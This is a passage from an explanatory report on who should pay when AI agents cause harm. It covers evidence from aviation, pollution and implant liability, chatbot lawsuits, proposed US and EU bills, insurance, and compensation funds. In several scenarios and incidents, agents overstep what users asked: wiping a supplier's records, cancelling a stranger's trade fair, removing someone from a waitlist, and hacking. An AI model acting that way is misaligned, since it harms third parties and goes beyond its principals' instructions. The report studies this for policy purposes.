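A safe harbour could reduce that fear. LawAI suggests that the EU could protect developers that report incidents from sanctions, as happens in aviation. If the protection also blocked lawsuits, however, victims would bear the losses from the incidents developers reported. A narrower rule could keep the report out of court while letting victims obtain the underlying logs.

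In the EU, victims may struggle to get those logs. The AI Act gives regulators access to developers' internal documents, but the Commission abandoned a proposed liability directive that would have helped people harmed by high-risk AI systems get evidence. The new product liability directive lets courts order disclosure only in claims it covers. The supplier whose order records were wiped would have to rely on national rules to find out what the developer knew.

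## What happened when other industries moved liability

The theories of alignment and monitoring depend on how companies and users respond when the law makes them pay for harm. Economists have studied this in other industries where a new law or court ruling moved liability from one party to another. Other things usually change at the same time, so the best studies compare people affected by the new rule with similar people who were not.

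### Small aircraft after 1994

By the early 1990s, lawsuits had badly damaged the US companies that made small planes. Injured people could sue over any plane a company had ever built, and thousands of planes from the 1930s and 1940s were still flying. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended most claims against manufacturers once a plane with fewer than 20 seats was 18 years old. About 65% of small planes were already that old when the law took effect.

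When liability moves from manufacturers to users, both usually change their behaviour, which makes it hard to tell whose change mattered. In this case, the manufacturers had designed the planes decades earlier and could do little to alter them, so any effect on accidents had to come mainly from owners and pilots.

Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, compared planes over 18 years old with younger ones, before and after the Act. They found that losing the right to sue reduced a plane's annual chance of an accident by about 11%, from 0.74%. They got almost the same result from planes that turned 18 in later years. They found no such drop when they tested an imaginary law passed in 1987. Their published paper put the reduction at 13.6%, according to Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

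Owners retired old planes sooner, and pilots flew much less at night. Measuring other precautions was harder, because records of seat belt use and inspections existed only for planes that had crashed, and careful pilots crash less. Helland and Tabarrok therefore looked at accidents that investigators blamed entirely on the weather, since these could happen to anyone. Among the planes in those accidents, recent inspections rose by 14.5%, and more pilots wore seat belts and filed flight plans.

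The main weakness is that it's unclear which accidents the Act prevented. In their 2008 draft, Helland and Tabarrok estimate that an 11% reduction would mean 58 fewer deaths a year. But when they separate minor accidents from major ones, only the minor ones fall, by nearly 100%, a drop they consider too large. In the published version, major accidents that didn't involve mechanical failure also fell, according to Marginal Revolution.

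The study is good evidence that users can become more careful when they bear more of the loss. But a careless pilot may die in the crash, whereas a user whose agent cancels a stranger's trade fair loses nothing unless someone makes her pay. The Act also let people on the ground continue to sue manufacturers, so the study can't show what would happen if a law stopped strangers from suing AI developers.

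Manufacturer liability may also have made flying more dangerous by raising prices. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) attributes a 90% fall in sales of new planes to the industry's liability costs, which rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. Owners kept flying old planes, and Nelson and Drews estimate that this raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Some buyers turned to homebuilt planes, which crashed more often.

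That estimate supports the case against manufacturer liability only if liability caused most of the fall in sales. A recession and high interest rates also hurt sales in the early 1980s. Still, AI users have similar alternatives. If liability made commercial agents expensive, some would keep using older models or assemble their own agents, as Andrew did in Melbourne.

### Parent companies and polluted land

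A 1980 US law, known as Superfund, makes the owners and operators of toxic sites pay to clean them up. A cleanup costs $43 million on average, which can bankrupt the company responsible. If that company is a subsidiary, the government may try to collect from its parent.

Before 1998, federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company was liable for a subsidiary's pollution. Some held a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to. Others did so only if the parent had abused the subsidiary's separate legal status, such as by using it to commit fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests. A parent that hadn't abused the subsidiary's status would be liable only if it had operated the polluting site itself. Appointing the subsidiary's directors and approving its budget weren't enough.

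Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used the earlier disagreement to measure the ruling's effect. They compared 1994–2003 data from plants in regions where parents gained protection with data from plants in regions where parents already had it. Their main comparisons are within the same parent company and within the same chemical, so a change at one parent or in the use of one chemical shouldn't distort the result.

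Ground pollution rose by about 5% to 9% at plants whose parent companies gained protection from liability. It didn't rise at plants in the same regions that had no parent company, which suggests that local economic conditions weren't the cause. The plants with protected parents weren't producing more, but they made 15% to 17% fewer equipment and process changes to reduce pollution. The effects were concentrated in financially weak subsidiaries, whose parents had been the most likely to have to pay.

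The plants reported their own emissions, though they could be fined for false reports. The percentages are hard to convert into pounds of waste because nearly 85% of the observations showed no ground pollution and the estimates use logarithms. The changes to equipment appeared in only about 5% of observations, so a fall of 15% to 17% is less than one percentage point.

This study can't separate the effect of profit from the effect of control, because the parent companies had both. They kept the profits, lost some of the liability and let safety decline, which seems to support the pairing claim. But they could also influence what their subsidiaries spent on equipment. A small shareholder would have profited too, without having any influence over that spending.

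The results for planes and factories differ because only the factories' parent companies could still do much to reduce the risk. Aircraft manufacturers could do little about a plane they had sold in 1970, so freeing them from lawsuits did little to reduce the safety of those planes. The parent companies could still pay for cleaner equipment, and they paid for less of it when the law protected them from liability. An AI developer that hosts its model is more like the parent companies, because it can keep changing the model.

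### Materials for medical implants

Developers often supply models to other businesses, which build the agents. Suppliers of plastics for medical implants were in a similar position. In the early 1990s, patients sued DuPont over jaw implants that another company had made with DuPont's Teflon. The implant company had gone bankrupt. DuPont, which earned very little from this use of its materials, stopped selling them for permanent implants. Congress gave suppliers more protection in 1998.

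Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, studied a rise in liability risk for companies that supplied plastics to implant makers. They compared the trend in implant innovation with trends in technologies less exposed to that rise. They found a "large and negative impact" on innovation in implants, but no significant effect on patents for the plastics themselves.

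This result is hard to use in setting policy mainly because a fall in innovation doesn't necessarily leave patients worse off. Some of the missing implants might have saved lives, while others might have failed as the jaw implants did.

A developer could respond as DuPont did, by refusing to supply a model for uses that bring in little money but could lead to huge claims. Suppose clinics pay a developer $200,000 a year for scheduling agents, and one serious mistake could cost the developer $5 million. The developer would be tempted to stop serving clinics, even if the agents helped patients more than they harmed them. It would be much less tempted to stop selling agents altogether, because they are a far more important part of its business than implant plastic was of DuPont's.

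Lawsuits can also affect companies that weren't sued. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2026) combined records of lawsuits against leading medical device companies with records of their new products. After a lawsuit, defendants introduced fewer new products, and so did other companies making the same category of device. The decline didn't spread to other categories, and patenting didn't slow.

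A newly discovered danger could explain part of this result, since it might both prompt lawsuits and reduce demand for every device of that type. If the lawsuits caused the decline, a suit over shopping agents might delay the release of rival shopping agents without slowing research at any company.

### Moving dangerous work to small companies

In 1973 Allied Chemical subcontracted production of the pesticide Kepone to a small company owned by two of its former employees. The plant polluted the James River in Virginia. Regulators fined the small company $3.8 million but collected nothing, because by then it was worth $32. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) gives this as an example of how companies can avoid liability by moving dangerous work elsewhere.

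Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied how often companies used small corporations to avoid liability. They looked at small companies formed between 1967 and 1980, when workers gained more power to sue over diseases that appear long after exposure. According to Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, they concluded that efforts to avoid liability had increased the number of small US corporations by about 20%.

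That is a very large effect for one cause, and the number of small companies was also growing for other reasons. Later evidence only partly supports it. Alberini and Austin studied toxic spills in states that adopted strict liability for pollution at different times. In their 1999 draft, they thought the movement of risky work to small firms was widespread. In a later version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, they concluded that small firms may have specialised in riskier work, but that their number "has not necessarily grown".

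Evidence from the oil industry is conflicting. In 1990, after the Exxon Valdez spill of 1989, Congress greatly increased liability for spills. Brooks found that the big oil companies' share of crude oil shipped between US ports rose from 28.8% in 1989 to 62.2% in 1990 and stayed above 60% through 1996. Many people had expected these companies to leave shipping to small firms with old tankers.

van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, cite figures that point the other way. Companies that owned just one ship held 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading with the US in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991. Much of that increase could have come before the new law. Brooks's figures have a weakness too, because the share more than doubled in a year when the law took effect only in August. The companies may have acted early, after seeing what the spill cost Exxon, but such a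 sudden jump could also reflect some change in how operators reported their voyages.

Brooks uses a numerical example to explain why the big companies might keep the work. In the example, an accident does $1,000 of damage. A large firm that does the work itself spends $10 on precautions, has a 1% chance of an accident, and expects a profit of $79. A contractor with only $500 would spend $2 and have a 2% chance of an accident. Because the contractor can pay only about half the damage, the two firms together expect a profit of $86, so the large firm hires the contractor.

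Now suppose that after an accident, a court might make the large firm pay whatever the contractor can't, with probability q. The expected joint profit falls to 86 − 10q, and hiring the contractor stops being worthwhile once q exceeds 70%. If the damage doubles to $2,000, the threshold falls to about 57%. Greater liability therefore encourages the large firm to do the work itself, provided a court is likely enough to hold it responsible for the contractor.

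If only the company operating an AI agent is liable, a large business that wants to use one could avoid liability by hiring a start-up with few assets to operate it. If the business and the agent's developer may also have to pay, both have a reason to check whether the start-up is careful.

### Chatbots before and after the lawsuits

Alberini and Austin found that strict liability made spills less severe. States with serious spills were more likely to adopt it, and the study accounted for this. Without that adjustment, a simple comparison can mislead. Their earlier work had found more spills in states with strict liability than in similar states without it, which made strict liability look useless or even harmful.

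Comparing AI companies has the same problem, because families are more likely to sue a company whose chatbot has already been linked to harm. Character.AI and OpenAI both made safety changes soon after families sued them over harm to minors, but both companies were also under growing pressure from other sources.

| Lawsuit | Safety change | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| A mother sues Character.AI's developer over her son's suicide, October 2024 | Character.AI announces stricter limits for minors the same week | Newspapers report the death, and the company has already added a suicide-prevention message |
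| Two Texas families sue the same company, December 2024 | It announces a separate model for teenagers within days | Texas's attorney general opens an investigation that week |
| The Raine family sues OpenAI, August 2025 | OpenAI adds parental controls in September | Federal regulators open an inquiry in September, and OpenAI had announced break reminders before the suit |
| More families sue Character.AI's developer, September 2025 | It ends open-ended chats for under-18s in November | California regulates companion chatbots in October, and US senators propose banning them for minors |

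The order of events is consistent with the lawsuits having caused the changes but doesn't prove that they did. A company can't design and test a new model for teenagers in three days, so some of the work must have started before the Texas families sued. It might have started because the company feared another lawsuit. In that case liability did encourage safety, but the date of the lawsuit is little help in working out when that began.

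Lawsuits also create publicity, which can persuade parents to cancel subscriptions and legislators to propose bans. Publicity can have an effect without a lawsuit. In August 2025, Meta restricted its chatbots' conversations with teenagers after Reuters reported on its internal rules and a senator opened an investigation. If Character.AI had faced the same news coverage and investigations but no lawsuits, it might have made many of the same changes.

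None of these events shows how much the companies spent on safety or how many teenagers the changes protected. A researcher would need a comparison group and figures for safety staff, testing or harmful conversations from before and after a change in liability. Akey and Appel could compare plants in different regions because a plant stays in one place. A developer usually sells the same model in every US state, so a new law in California could also change what it sells in Texas.

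The EU's new product liability directive might make a better test. Researchers could compare models released shortly before and after it takes effect on 9 December 2026, much as Helland and Tabarrok compared planes younger and older than 18 years. But developers have known the date for two years and could have prepared early or rushed to release models before it. Large updates that bring older models under the new rules would also blur the comparison.

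### How far these results apply to agents

The aircraft study offers the most support for making users liable, but pilots are unusually well prepared to take care. They need a licence and regular reviews, and their planes need inspections. Helland and Tabarrok note that pilots also have a great deal of safety information, and warn that reducing manufacturers' liability might not make consumers more careful in other industries.

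Most people who use an agent have no training and know little about how often it fails. They can still take some precautions like avoiding night flights, such as not giving the agent access to a bank account. These precautions are easier than finding mistakes in the agent's work, which even programmers often fail to do. User liability is therefore more likely to change which tasks people give an agent than how well they check its work.

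The aircraft study also depends on the product staying the same. Helland and Tabarrok measured how owners treated existing planes, and couldn't tell whether manufacturers put less effort into the safety of new planes because their liability would end after 18 years. An AI developer may replace its model several times a year, so a rule reducing its liability could affect the next version within months.

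An open model downloaded two years ago is more like an old Cessna, because only the person running it can still limit what it does or stop using it. The aircraft evidence gives some support for moving liability to users in such cases. A rule based on age alone would be a mistake, though, because a developer that hosts an old model still controls it. And if liability ended when support did, a developer could escape claims by ending support just as the model's faults came to light.

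## Bills, insurance and compensation schemes

Several legislators have drafted bills that would settle who pays for the harm an AI agent causes. The bills take opposite approaches, and none of the federal ones had become law as of early December 2026. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

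The Trump administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. But the main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an agent acted on its own. Gabriel Weil warned in the same article that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

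The bills differ in who pays, what the victim has to prove, whether a contract can move the cost to someone else, and how a developer benefits from taking care.

### Bills that make developers pay

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in the U.S. Congress in September 2025. It would create a federal product liability claim for harm caused by AI. Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about the product. They would also be strictly liable for defective and unreasonably dangerous products, even if they had been careful. In most design cases the victim would still have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, so much of the usual argument over whether a product is defective would remain.

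The bill counts financial injury as harm, so the organiser of a trade fair that an agent cancelled could sue, although the EU's product liability directive excludes that loss. A business's right to sue is less certain, because the bill lists attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals as those who may sue, but not companies.

Under the bill, anyone who uses an AI system, even for personal purposes, is a deployer, so Andrew in Melbourne would be one. A deployer who licenses the system isn't liable for the developer's failings "solely by reason of ownership or use". The deployer is liable as a developer would be only if they substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. This comes close to rejecting the pairing claim outright, though the bill refers to ownership of the system, not of its output.

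One exception could hurt ordinary users. If the developer is insolvent, beyond the court's reach or otherwise unable to answer for the harm, the deployer can be liable in its place. Suppose a subscriber's agent cancels the trade fair because of a design defect, and the start-up that made the agent has gone bankrupt. She could owe the full $50,000 for a defect she had no way of finding. The bill lets her seek reimbursement from the developer, but that right is worth little against a bankrupt company. The exception makes sense for an airline that chose a risky supplier, but much less for someone with a $20 subscription.

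The AI LEAD Act would also void contract terms that waive a victim's rights, restrict where or how someone can sue, or unreasonably limit liability. OpenAI's arbitration clause and Anthropic's liability cap would both be vulnerable. The bill doesn't mention indemnities that users owe to developers. Anthropic could argue that its indemnity doesn't limit its liability, since the injured stranger still gets paid. The subscriber could reply that it does in effect, because she has to reimburse Anthropic for the full amount.

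Other proposals followed the agent incidents of 2026. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make both operators and developers of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). In Stanciuc's account, developers would be liable if they failed to reasonably limit their models' hacking skills, which is a negligence standard. Hawley's support for new rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) noted.

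Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill is meant to make it easier for third parties to sue.

The draft SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and one Republican in the House, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this liability regime "ambitious" and note that most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

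Liability would depend largely on whose intention counts. If Andrew asked only for gym bookings, nobody intended the stranger's removal, and Anthropic would be the obvious defendant. If he had already asked to reach the top of the list, Anthropic could argue that he intended the result and the agent only supplied the method. Agency law has the same difficulty with these facts. Still, a rule of this kind would make the company that trained the agent pay when the agent uses harmful methods nobody asked for, and that company is best able to prevent this.

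### The Future of Life Institute's model bills

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has published two model bills that any US state could adopt. Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* treats large general-purpose models as products and their developers as manufacturers. A developer could avoid that status only by proving that someone else altered the model in a way the developer couldn't reasonably have foreseen, and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning wouldn't count as such an alteration.

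Developers, distributors and deployers would be jointly and severally liable for a defective model, each to the extent that its own conduct helped cause the harm. "Deployer" again includes ordinary users. Any clause that makes someone else in the chain indemnify the developer would be void, and so would terms of service that waive or limit claims. If Anthropic paid the trade fair's organiser, it could ask a court to make the subscriber contribute according to her part in causing the loss, but it couldn't use the contract to demand the whole sum from her.

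A court would treat the developer's care only as evidence of whether the model was defective, and would consider its testing, security, monitoring and control mechanisms. A control that is "impractical to exercise under realistic operational conditions" wouldn't be enough to defeat the claim. That wording fits approval screens well, because many programmers say they approve risky actions without looking closely. The developer would also have to keep logs and test results for six years. If they were missing, a court could draw conclusions against it, which removes much of the advantage of deleting awkward records.

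The model bill leaves a large gap because it relies on each state's existing product liability law, which generally doesn't cover purely financial loss. The trade fair's organiser might still have no product claim, even though the model was a product and the developer was its manufacturer.

The companion bill, Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act), declares the development and release of the most capable models an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. Even if they had followed good practice, developers would be strictly liable for harm that killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or did more than $1 billion of property damage.

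Under the bill, deaths, injuries and property damage can add up over 12 months, so it doesn't cover only single disasters. If courts treated deleted records as damaged property, losses of $100,000 at each of 10,001 suppliers would together pass the $1 billion threshold.

The Future of Life Institute (2026) presents the exemption for deployers and users as protection from "predatory contracts", and the bill voids any clause that makes them indemnify a developer. The exemption covers only the new strict liability, so a hospital that used a model recklessly could still face an ordinary negligence claim. Developers that release a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, even if someone else had modified the model.

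The ARCH Act has no insurance requirement, so a disaster that cost more than the developer owned would still leave many victims unpaid.

### Bills that protect developers

Some legislators would give immunity to developers who publish more about their models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls this a "carrot", in contrast to the "stick" of liability, because a company with immunity has less to fear from being open.

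The *RISE Act of 2025*, a bill introduced by U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis, would apply when a licensed professional such as a doctor, lawyer or accountant uses AI to serve a client. The developer would be immune from claims over the AI's errors if it published two documents and kept them up to date. One would describe the model's training data, test results and limitations. The other would contain the instructions that shape its behaviour, including hidden ones. The developer would also have to warn professionals about known failures.

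Recklessness or wilful misconduct would end the immunity. Failing to update the documents within 30 days of a new version or a newly discovered flaw would also end it, but only if that failure caused the harm.

In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), the Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis explains that professionals would keep their existing duties and must verify the system's outputs and stand behind their advice. This is easier to defend for professionals than for consumers, since professionals are trained and often have malpractice insurance. But an insurer that paid a claim could no longer recover the money from an immune developer, so premiums would also have to cover the developer's mistakes.

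Suppose a licensed accountant uses a bookkeeping agent for a client, and the agent wipes a supplier's records, causing the supplier a $100,000 loss. The immunity isn't limited to claims by clients, so the supplier couldn't sue a developer that had met the conditions. A software company that sells the agent under its own name also counts as a developer and could qualify. If both qualified, the supplier could sue only the accountant, and would probably get nothing if the accountant had taken reasonable care.

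The developer's immunity depends on whether the user is licensed, not on who owns the output, even though the result looks like sole liability for the owner. If an unlicensed bookkeeper at the same firm had given the agent the same task, the firm would still own the ledgers, but the developer would have no immunity.

Disclosure under the RISE Act is also voluntary. A developer with alarming documents could keep them private and accept the ordinary risk of being sued, so the Act is most attractive to developers whose documents are least alarming.

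An Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), would create a much broader shield, protecting developers from liability for "critical harms". These are disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion of property damage, and that involve either weapons of mass destruction or an AI acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime for a person. Developers would be protected only if they did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly, and if they had published a safety protocol, followed it before release, and published a report on their tests. Senator Bill Cunningham filed the bill on 4 February 2026, and it went to the Senate's Assignments committee the same day, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Model Safety* (2026).

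Under this threshold, if a careless developer's model seriously injured 99 people, all of them could sue, but if it injured 100, the developer could be immune from every claim. There may be an argument for capping a company's liability after a disaster, but it is hard to see one for giving 100 victims less than 99 would get.

SB 3444 and the ARCH Act use similar thresholds but reach opposite results. When more than 100 people die, the ARCH Act makes the developer liable for all the harm even if it was careful, while SB 3444 exempts the developer even if it was careless, provided that it published the required documents and wasn't reckless.

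| Bill | Who pays | What the victim must show | Can a contract shift the cost? | What a careful developer gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developer, sometimes deployer | Carelessness, a broken promise or a defect | Waivers and unreasonable limits are void; user indemnities aren't mentioned | A defence to negligence, but not to strict liability for a defect |
| RISE Act | The professional, if the developer qualifies | The professional's fault under ordinary law | Not addressed | Immunity, if it also discloses |
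| SB 3444 | Anyone except a developer that qualifies | Intent or recklessness, to reach that developer | Not addressed | Immunity, if it also publishes safety documents |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Developer, distributor and deployer | A defect | No | Evidence that the model wasn't defective |
| ARCH Act | Developers only | That the model caused a catastrophe | No | No defence |

None of these bills makes liability depend on who owns the output.

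### Europe's abandoned directive

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it. The directive would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, without specifying who was liable or introducing strict liability. If a victim showed that a company had broken a duty meant to prevent the harm, and that the breach had probably influenced what the AI did, a court could have presumed that the breach caused the AI's behaviour. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

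That help would have mattered most for losses the EU's product liability directive doesn't cover, such as the supplier's wiped records. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for trying again.

In 2020 the European Parliament came closer to pairing ownership with liability when it asked the Commission for strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI. Its draft defined the main operator as someone who both had some control over the risk and benefited from the system's operation, but the draft had no provision on who owned the output. The Commission never proposed it as law.

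### Treating the agent's acts as the company's own

A simpler rule would ignore fault entirely. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that whoever runs a model should be liable for its actions as if they had done the same things themselves. Anthropic would be responsible for Claude even when running it on Google's hardware. Google would be responsible if it ran the Chinese model Kimi, and so would a person who ran DeepSeek at home.

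Where the law requires intent, a court would ask whether the AI had it. The court would therefore treat OpenAI as having itself hacked Hugging Face, even if no employee wanted that. This would close the gap in the hacking law, but courts would have to attribute intentions to software, which Desai and Riedl oppose and which Ayres and Balkin's objective standards are designed to avoid.

In the Melbourne case, Andrew ran OpenClaw but Anthropic presumably ran Claude, so Anthropic would be liable for the removal. If Andrew had run a model on his own computer, he would be liable instead. His rights in the agent's messages could be the same in both cases.

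A commenter on the post points out that the company would have no reason to avoid learning about its model's faults, which is also an advantage of strict liability generally.

The proposal is weakest in covering crimes as well as damages, and it works better as a rule about compensation. Another commenter compares the AI's owner to a dog's owner, who might reasonably pay for a victim's stitches but shouldn't be treated as having bitten the victim. The reply in the post is that an AI is more like an employee than a dog. That comparison supports criminal liability less than it seems to because, as a third commenter points out, prosecutors seldom charge a company over one ordinary employee's misconduct. A person running a model at home could also set up a company just to hold the risk.

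### Paying the victim before deciding who was at fault

All of these proposals leave the victim to find a defendant, sue and collect. Great Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 instead requires the insurer to compensate the victim if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The victim doesn't have to prove that the car was defective or that anyone was careless. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone who would have been liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer.

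The Act leaves open who ultimately pays, but it moves the difficult lawsuit from an injured pedestrian to an insurance company, which has lawyers, data and many similar cases. If the car's owner made forbidden changes to the software, or knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update, the insurer still has to pay an injured stranger but may recover the money from the person responsible.

The scheme depends on conditions that don't yet hold for AI agents. Drivers already have to buy insurance, cars have number plates, and a crash is usually easy to notice. The person who lost first place on the Melbourne waitlist may not know that an agent was involved. The Act covers only death, injury and property damage, so an identical law for AI agents would pay nothing for a cancelled trade fair.

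### The $50,000 loss under a pay-first rule

Suppose a US state adopted a wider version that covered financial loss and required insurance for any agent able to make bookings. If the subscriber's agent then cancels the stranger's trade fair, her insurer pays the stranger $50,000 once the log shows that the agent did it.

The insurer then sues the developer. If the state divides damages by fault, and a court finds the developer 80% to blame and the subscriber 20%, the insurer recovers $40,000 and spreads the remaining $10,000 across all its customers' premiums.

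| What happens next | Insurer bears | Developer bears | Subscriber bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer recovers the developer's share | $10,000 | $40,000 | $0 |
| Anthropic then enforces its indemnity, and she can pay only $5,000 | $10,000 | $35,000 | $5,000 |
| Insurer has only her contract rights against Anthropic | $49,880 | $120 | $0 |
| Nobody was careless and nothing was defective | $50,000 | $0 | $0 |

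These figures leave out legal fees, premiums and any deductible. The scheme's main advantage over negligence is that the stranger bears none of the loss in any row.

The other rows show that the outcome depends heavily on details that have little to do with insurance. In the British scheme, the insurer takes over the victim's claim. If it took over only the subscriber's claim, Anthropic's cap would limit the recovery to $120, and Anthropic would have almost no reason to prevent the next cancellation. Anthropic's indemnity could also make the subscriber pay part of the bill even though she had bought insurance. A pay-first rule for agents would therefore need a ban on such indemnities, like the one in the Future of Life Institute's bills.

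Insurance could give users a financial reason to choose safer agents even when they can't judge safety themselves. In the invented alignment example, the expected harm per task is $5 for the unaligned agent and $2 for the aligned one. A user who gives an agent 500 tasks a year would rarely see an accident, but her annual premium, before the insurer's own costs, would be $2,500 for the unaligned agent and $1,000 for the aligned one. She would be willing to pay the developer an extra $1,000 a year for alignment to save $1,500 on insurance.

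Insuring users works only if the insurer charges different premiums for different agents. To do that, it would need accident records for each model, but developers replace their models so often that last year's records are a poor guide. Insured users may also check their agents' work less, since the insurer pays for the harm. A deductible of a few hundred dollars would give them some reason to be careful without exposing them to the whole loss.

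### Will insurers cover agents?

Many insurers, however, have been moving towards excluding AI from their cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that adds them to a business's general liability policy can refuse to pay for injuries or property damage arising from generative AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans at the time to use them.

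A business could believe that its ordinary insurance policy covers its AI agent and find out after an accident that it doesn't. If the business can't pay, the victim has to seek compensation from a solvent developer.

Specialist cover is also growing. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling policies through Lloyd's of London for losses caused by failing AI tools. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance for agents with a safety standard and audits. An insurer has good reason to test an agent properly because it has to pay for accidents, whereas a developer testing its own product may prefer to find few faults. Insurers may soon have more evidence to use, since the White House has told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Hashim and colleagues.

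Insurers worry most about many losses at once. Car crashes are mostly independent, so a company that insures a million cars can predict its total claims fairly well. But one bad update to a popular model could make 10,000 agents cancel the wrong event on the same afternoon. At $50,000 each, the losses would total $500 million. A law requiring insurance would achieve little if insurers refused to sell it or sold it only with a limit far below the possible loss.

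### Funds and shared pools

A public fund can pay victims when private insurers won't. The US set one up for vaccines in 1986, after lawsuits drove several manufacturers out of the market. The fund's money comes from a tax on each dose of 75 cents per disease it prevents. If a listed injury appears within a set time after vaccination, the injured person doesn't have to prove that the vaccine was defective or caused the injury, unless the government shows another cause. People must apply to the fund before they can sue a manufacturer, and in 2011 the Supreme Court held that they can't sue over a vaccine's design at all.

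The vaccine bargain protected manufacturers from lawsuits and gave victims a fund. The AI bills RISE and SB 3444 would give developers similar protection and require them to publish documents, but would not create such a fund.

A similar fund for agents would pay victims quickly, but a flat tax would give developers little reason to make their agents safer. Suppose ten developers each sell a million tasks a year, with $5 of expected harm per task. A tax of $5 per task raises the $50 million needed. If one developer spends $2 million on alignment and total harm falls by $3 million, the tax falls to $4.70. That developer saves just $300,000, while its nine competitors save a combined $2.7 million. The developer would keep the whole $3 million saving only if the fund charged each developer according to its own agents' record.

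Vaccines are also a special case because regulators test them before sale and because they protect people who don't take them. Neither is true of an agent that books gym classes. A fund can also be hard to claim from. A separate US programme for COVID vaccine injuries required stronger proof and set a one-year deadline, and by 2025 it had paid only a few dozen of more than 13,000 claims.

Nuclear power offers a better model for covering the cost of disasters. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large US reactor must buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, all these operators have to contribute, which brings the total available to roughly $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a financial interest in how safely the others run their plants, and the industry set up its own inspection body after the Three Mile Island accident.

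AI developers could share a pool in the same way. There are far fewer leading developers than reactors, so each would have to promise much more money, and a disaster that bankrupted one might weaken the others' ability to pay. Price-Anderson also limits the industry's total liability and leaves Congress to decide how to handle damage above the limit. After a large enough AI disaster, taxpayers or the victims would still bear most of the cost.
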